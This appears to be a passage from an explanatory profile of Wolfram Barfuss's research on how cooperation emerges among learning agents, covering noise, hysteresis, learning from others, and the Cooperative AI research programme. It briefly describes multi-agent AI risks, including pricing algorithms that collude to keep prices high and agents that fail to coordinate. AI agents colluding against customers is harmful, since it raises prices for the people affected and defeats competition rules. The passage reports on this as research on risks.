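- **Win-Stay, Lose-Shift:** both cooperate if they did the same thing last time, whether that was cooperating or defecting. After a slip by one player they both defect once and then return to cooperation.

Only the last of these supports lasting cooperation. A player who defects against it gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, so without random exploration the strategy is stable if the discount factor exceeds 0.5. Exploration raises this threshold to about 0.60 when ε is 0.1 and 0.93 when ε is 0.3.

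To test whether agents would reach the stable strategy, Barfuss and Meylahn ran deterministic equations from 250 random starting points. Even at the best settings, which required both ε and the learning rate to be small, only 40–50% of the starting points led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. They then put the noise back by letting agents learn from finite batches of about 2,000 or 4,000 rounds. More than 80% of 1,000 runs ended in this cooperative strategy, and in further tests many settings came close to 100%.

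Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesized that random fluctuations push agents out of the other two strategies more easily than out of the cooperative one, so over time the runs collect in the cooperative strategy. They said that a formal theory was missing.

Geng and colleagues have since supplied part of one, for a simpler game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Learners escape from either state at a rate that falls exponentially as the batch grows. In this game, noise favours cooperation if cooperating is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. When cooperating is much riskier, the same formulas imply that noise favours defection. Noise therefore promotes cooperation only when mutual cooperation is harder to leave than mutual defection, so the title of the 2023 paper is somewhat too general.

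Agents that updated after every round also ended up cooperating almost always, but they needed about a million rounds, while the batch learners needed about 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that a well-known 1990s study by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found little cooperation between two learners partly because it stopped too early.

They wrote with two practical readers in mind, designers of AI systems, who may want cooperation, and competition authorities, who may want to prevent it, because pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high are also cooperating, at the customer's expense. It is unclear how well the numbers apply to either case, since the study covers two identical learners, one game and one kind of exploration.

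### A proposal to the Cooperative AI community

Barfuss set out the programme behind these papers on 19 May 2022, in an online seminar of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also funded him that year. Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at cooperating with one another and with people.

In *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Barfuss (2022) argued that complex systems theory explains how cooperation emerges in groups but makes the individuals deliberately simple. Machine learning and cognitive science study capable individuals in changing environments but pay little attention to the group. Few people had therefore modelled how cooperation emerges among individuals who learn for themselves. Barfuss warned that basic principles of collective cooperation might never be built into advanced AI systems, and that groups of machines and people might cooperate less well than they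 could.

As a remedy, he proposed combining multi-agent learning with nonlinear dynamics and evolutionary game theory. The papers on perception and noise show what this can offer AI researchers. Both use the equations to find conditions under which a group does better with worse information, contrary to the usual assumption that better information helps a learner. The games they studied were very small, though, and it remained to be shown that the same effects occur in the large systems that AI researchers build.

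The discussants were Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies collective behaviour, and Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. Both later co-wrote the 2025 paper *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* with Barfuss, Levin and Meylahn. The paper has the same title as the talk.

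## What does he do at Bonn, and what has he said about AI?

Barfuss's group at Bonn is small. Its page at ZEF lists five members, including Barfuss, and one vacancy. The group builds models of collective learning and uses them to look for "critical leverage points" in the shift to a sustainable society. It also promises to make its models open source and reproducible, and to train other modellers.

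At the end of his May 2025 talk, Barfuss pointed the audience to free material for a course, *Complex Systems Modeling of Human-Environment Interactions*, and to pyCRLD, a free Python package that he described as work in progress. CRLD stands for *collective reinforcement learning dynamics*, which uses averaged equations like those in his doctoral work to study groups of learners.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded part of this research. It lists a grant of €172,000 to Barfuss for 2023 to 2025 to study when and how agents learn to cooperate without their designer intending it. The plan was to study large public-goods games, which resemble the problem of sharing the cost of limiting climate change. Barfuss's February 2024 CV instead lists foundation funding in 2022 and again from 2024. The foundation may count from the year of the award and Barfuss from the start of the work. The 2022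 funding seems to have been separate, although the foundation does not list it.

### A programme for two fields

By December 2024 the foundation had listed one output from the grant, the article *Collective cooperative intelligence*, which PNAS published in June 2025. It is a perspective, a type of article that argues for a direction of research. Barfuss designed and carried out the work, and all 14 authors helped write the article. Two of them, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, work at Google DeepMind.

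Barfuss argued in the 2022 seminar for joining complex systems science with multi-agent learning. He and his colleagues have since expanded that argument, and the table summarizes their comparison of the two fields.

| | Complex systems science | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Order of work** | Understand cooperation, then improve it | Improve cooperation, then understand it |
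| **Individuals** | Simple and often identical | Capable of learning, and may differ |
| **Cooperation** | One of the available actions | A behaviour that agents must discover |
| **Environment** | Small or absent | Large and changing |
| **Main weakness** | Neglects how individuals think and what surrounds them | Costly, noisy and hard to interpret |

The difference in the third row is easy to underestimate. In a typical complex-systems model, a fisher simply chooses "cooperate". In a large learning simulation, fishers move around a virtual lake and have to work out for themselves which sequence of moves amounts to restraint. The first kind of model can show exactly when cooperation spreads, but it leaves out how fishers learn what cooperation is.

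Complex systems models also tend to assume that people copy whoever is doing best. This requires everyone to want the same things and to see how well others are doing. A rich state and a poor one negotiating over emissions don't meet those conditions. In models built with reinforcement learning, each agent can pursue its own reward instead.

CRLD, the proposed bridge, applies the averaged equations to the agents, rewards and changing environments of reinforcement learning, but the environments must be kept small. Barfuss told his audience in 2025 that this was "not a new idea". Economists, physicists, biologists, sociologists and engineers had written such equations for different purposes, and CRLD gives their scattered work a common name. The perspective mainly adds the proposal to put cooperation at the centre.

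Its minimal example is a version of the 2020 collapse game in which the environment has a 20% chance of collapsing each round if both players defect, compared with 2% a year in the earlier version. Because collapse comes sooner, the players need less patience to cooperate. With a discount factor below 0.7 they always learn to defect, and above 0.85 they always learn to cooperate. In between, the outcome depends on where they start.

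This small game already behaves in ways that could mislead an observer:

- Two pairs of learners with nearly identical starting strategies seem to settle after about 180 steps. They stay put for more than 200 further steps, then head off to opposite outcomes.
- At a discount factor of about 0.75, learning takes roughly twice as long as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones. Such slowing could serve as a warning that a group is near a tipping point.
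- If the discount factor rises slowly while the players keep learning, they switch to cooperation at about 0.83. If it then falls, they keep cooperating until about 0.7.

The last effect is *hysteresis*, in which a system's state depends on its history. In the model, a temporary rise in concern for the future can produce lasting cooperation. This would matter a good deal for policy if it held among people, but the example has only two players, who learn by an idealised rule.

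Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that many studies of this kind cover just two agents in an unchanging game. They list five areas for research:

- which details of a learning algorithm matter for the group
- when sudden shifts and hysteresis occur, in small models and in large simulations
- how cooperation changes when agents have richer minds, with curiosity, say, or an internal model of the world
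- how large and varied groups come to cooperate
- which environments help or hinder them

They consider it "highly likely" that large learning systems show the same phenomena as the equations. This is the weakest step in the argument, because they did not test it and because Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss later found that averaging can hide what even two simple learners do. The programme therefore needs the proposed comparisons with laboratory experiments and field data.

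### Learning from another's choice

In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, a paper about internal models, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) asked how quickly agents learn when to rely on each other. *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted the paper in 2026. Paula Tittel is at Leibniz University Hannover, and Richard Mann is Barfuss's former colleague in Leeds. Neither agent's choice affects the other's reward in the game they studied, so it is not a social dilemma and concerns learning from others rather than cooperating with them.

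In each round the world is in state A or state B. An agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the state and loses 1 otherwise. It can't see the state, only a noisy signal that points strongly or weakly to A or to B, and it has to learn from its rewards what the signals mean. In the two-agent version, a coin flip decides who chooses first, and the second agent sees the first agent's choice as well as its own signal.

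Suppose that both states are equally likely and that the noise is at the level where company helps most. The paper's formulas then give these odds for one agent's signal:

| | Points to the right state | Points to the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong signal** | 36% | 14% |
| **Weak signal** | 28% | 22% |

An agent on its own follows its signal, is right 64% of the time and earns an average of 0.28 a round. The second of two agents does better if it follows its own signal when that signal is strong (right 72% of the time) and copies the first agent when it is weak (right 56% of the time). The agents learn this rule, "copy when uncertain", without being programmed to. It makes the second agent right 68% of the time and raises its reward to 0.36. The first agent gains nothing, so the average for the two is 0.32, or 14% more than an agent earns alone.

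This is the largest gain in the study. It shrinks when signals are so clear that nobody needs help. It also disappears when one state is more common and the signals are so poor that the first agent ignores them and bets on the common state. Learning together never led to lower final rewards than learning alone.

How fast the agents learn depends on what they know. *Model-based* agents learn as if they understood how their environment works, so they can correct their behaviour even in situations they rarely meet. *Model-free* agents learn only in proportion to their own experience. Both kinds end up with the same gains in reward, but model-free agents take roughly ten to a hundred times as long. In most conditions, adding a second agent roughly doubles the learning speed of model-based agents and halves that of model-free agents. Near the points where the best rule changes, learning slows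 sharply, and even model-based pairs can be slower than a single agent.

The twofold speed-up comes mostly from assuming that watching the other agent takes no time. Two agents who take turns each receive a reward once per round instead of after every action. Barfuss and colleagues in effect make this assumption when they double the rewards to compensate. In the model-based equation, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Much of the speed-up would vanish if watching took as long as acting. The assumption is more realistic for someone who glances at a busy restaurant than for someone who has to wait for a colleague to finish a trial.

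Pairs of model-free agents take longer to learn because each agent sits out half the turns and so meets each situation less often. The delay matters little in practice, because the pairs reach 98% of a lone agent's final reward about as fast as the lone agent does. They spend most of the remaining time learning to do better than that.

Barfuss and colleagues argue that AI systems with explicit models of the world should speed up learning in mixed groups of humans and machines, while purely reactive systems may slow it down even if the group eventually finds good solutions. This has some support from earlier machine-learning experiments, in which model-free agents failed to learn from others until researchers added a component that modelled the environment. But the design principle remains a hypothesis about humans, because the study included no people. Its model-based agents also had a perfect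 model from the start, which no real AI system has. As next steps, Barfuss and colleagues propose studying larger groups and agents that have to build their own models.

### Views on AI

Barfuss has said little about AI in his own name, and only in general terms. In the May 2025 talk, after arguing that the planetary commons are hard to protect, he showed a slide headed "Intelligent technology should also cooperate". He supported the point by quoting Allan Dafoe and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that scientists should rethink AI as "deeply social". He also advised modellers to aim for understanding and leave "scaling for engineering" aside, which sets his own work apart from building ever larger systems. In a separate post, he called the risks from interacting AI systems under-appreciated.

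The fullest account of those risks to carry his name is a report with 44 authors that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together. In one experiment, two language models trained on American and Indian traffic rules had to make way for an ambulance, and blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training did so in 2 of 40.
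- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in a social dilemma.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

They also name seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new security threats. A central claim is that making each AI system faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict, because users' interests differ. Newer experiments fit the general concern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) traced much of the safety gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that groups of users fared worse with one agent each than with a single shared agent.

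Signing the report did not commit an author to all of its claims, but Barfuss led its section on destabilising dynamics, which applies ideas from his own research to AI safety. Its main example is the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms reacted to one another faster than people could step in, and later studies concluded that they worsened the crash but did not cause it. The section also includes a warning about chaos among learning agents, with the caveat that nobody was known to have seen it in the most advanced AI systems of the time.

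The same section discusses rules for safety-critical settings. Regulators could require automatic pauses in the interactions between systems, as stock exchanges do when prices swing too far, or limit how often agents learn and how many may interact. The pauses would briefly interrupt running systems, not halt AI development. Barfuss appears to have made no public statement in his own name on extinction risk from AI, a pause in its development or its regulation.

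Barfuss co-signed a second report, from late 2025, on what AI can do for sustainability research. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) calls responsible uses of AI in this field "an urgent necessity", but also warns about AI's environmental footprint, bias and unequal access. Google DeepMind paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and design, and employs two of the 29 authors. The chapter on collective decisions is a better guide to Barfuss's views than the concluding chapter, because he is first author of the former and is not named as an author of the latter.

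In that chapter, Barfuss, Victor Galaz, Jobst Heitzig and two others are more cautious. They describe language models that summarise climate pledges or mediate debates, and learning agents that search for better taxes. In one such project, a learned tax policy beat several established ones on total welfare and equality, though only in a simulation. They warn that large learning simulations are expensive and hard to interpret, and that language models that stand in for citizens may oversimplify or misrepresent marginalised groups. Making a model more transparent does not automatically improve the decisions people make with it. They also point out that climate policy involves disputes over values and who gets what, which can end in political gridlock even when people use AI properly.
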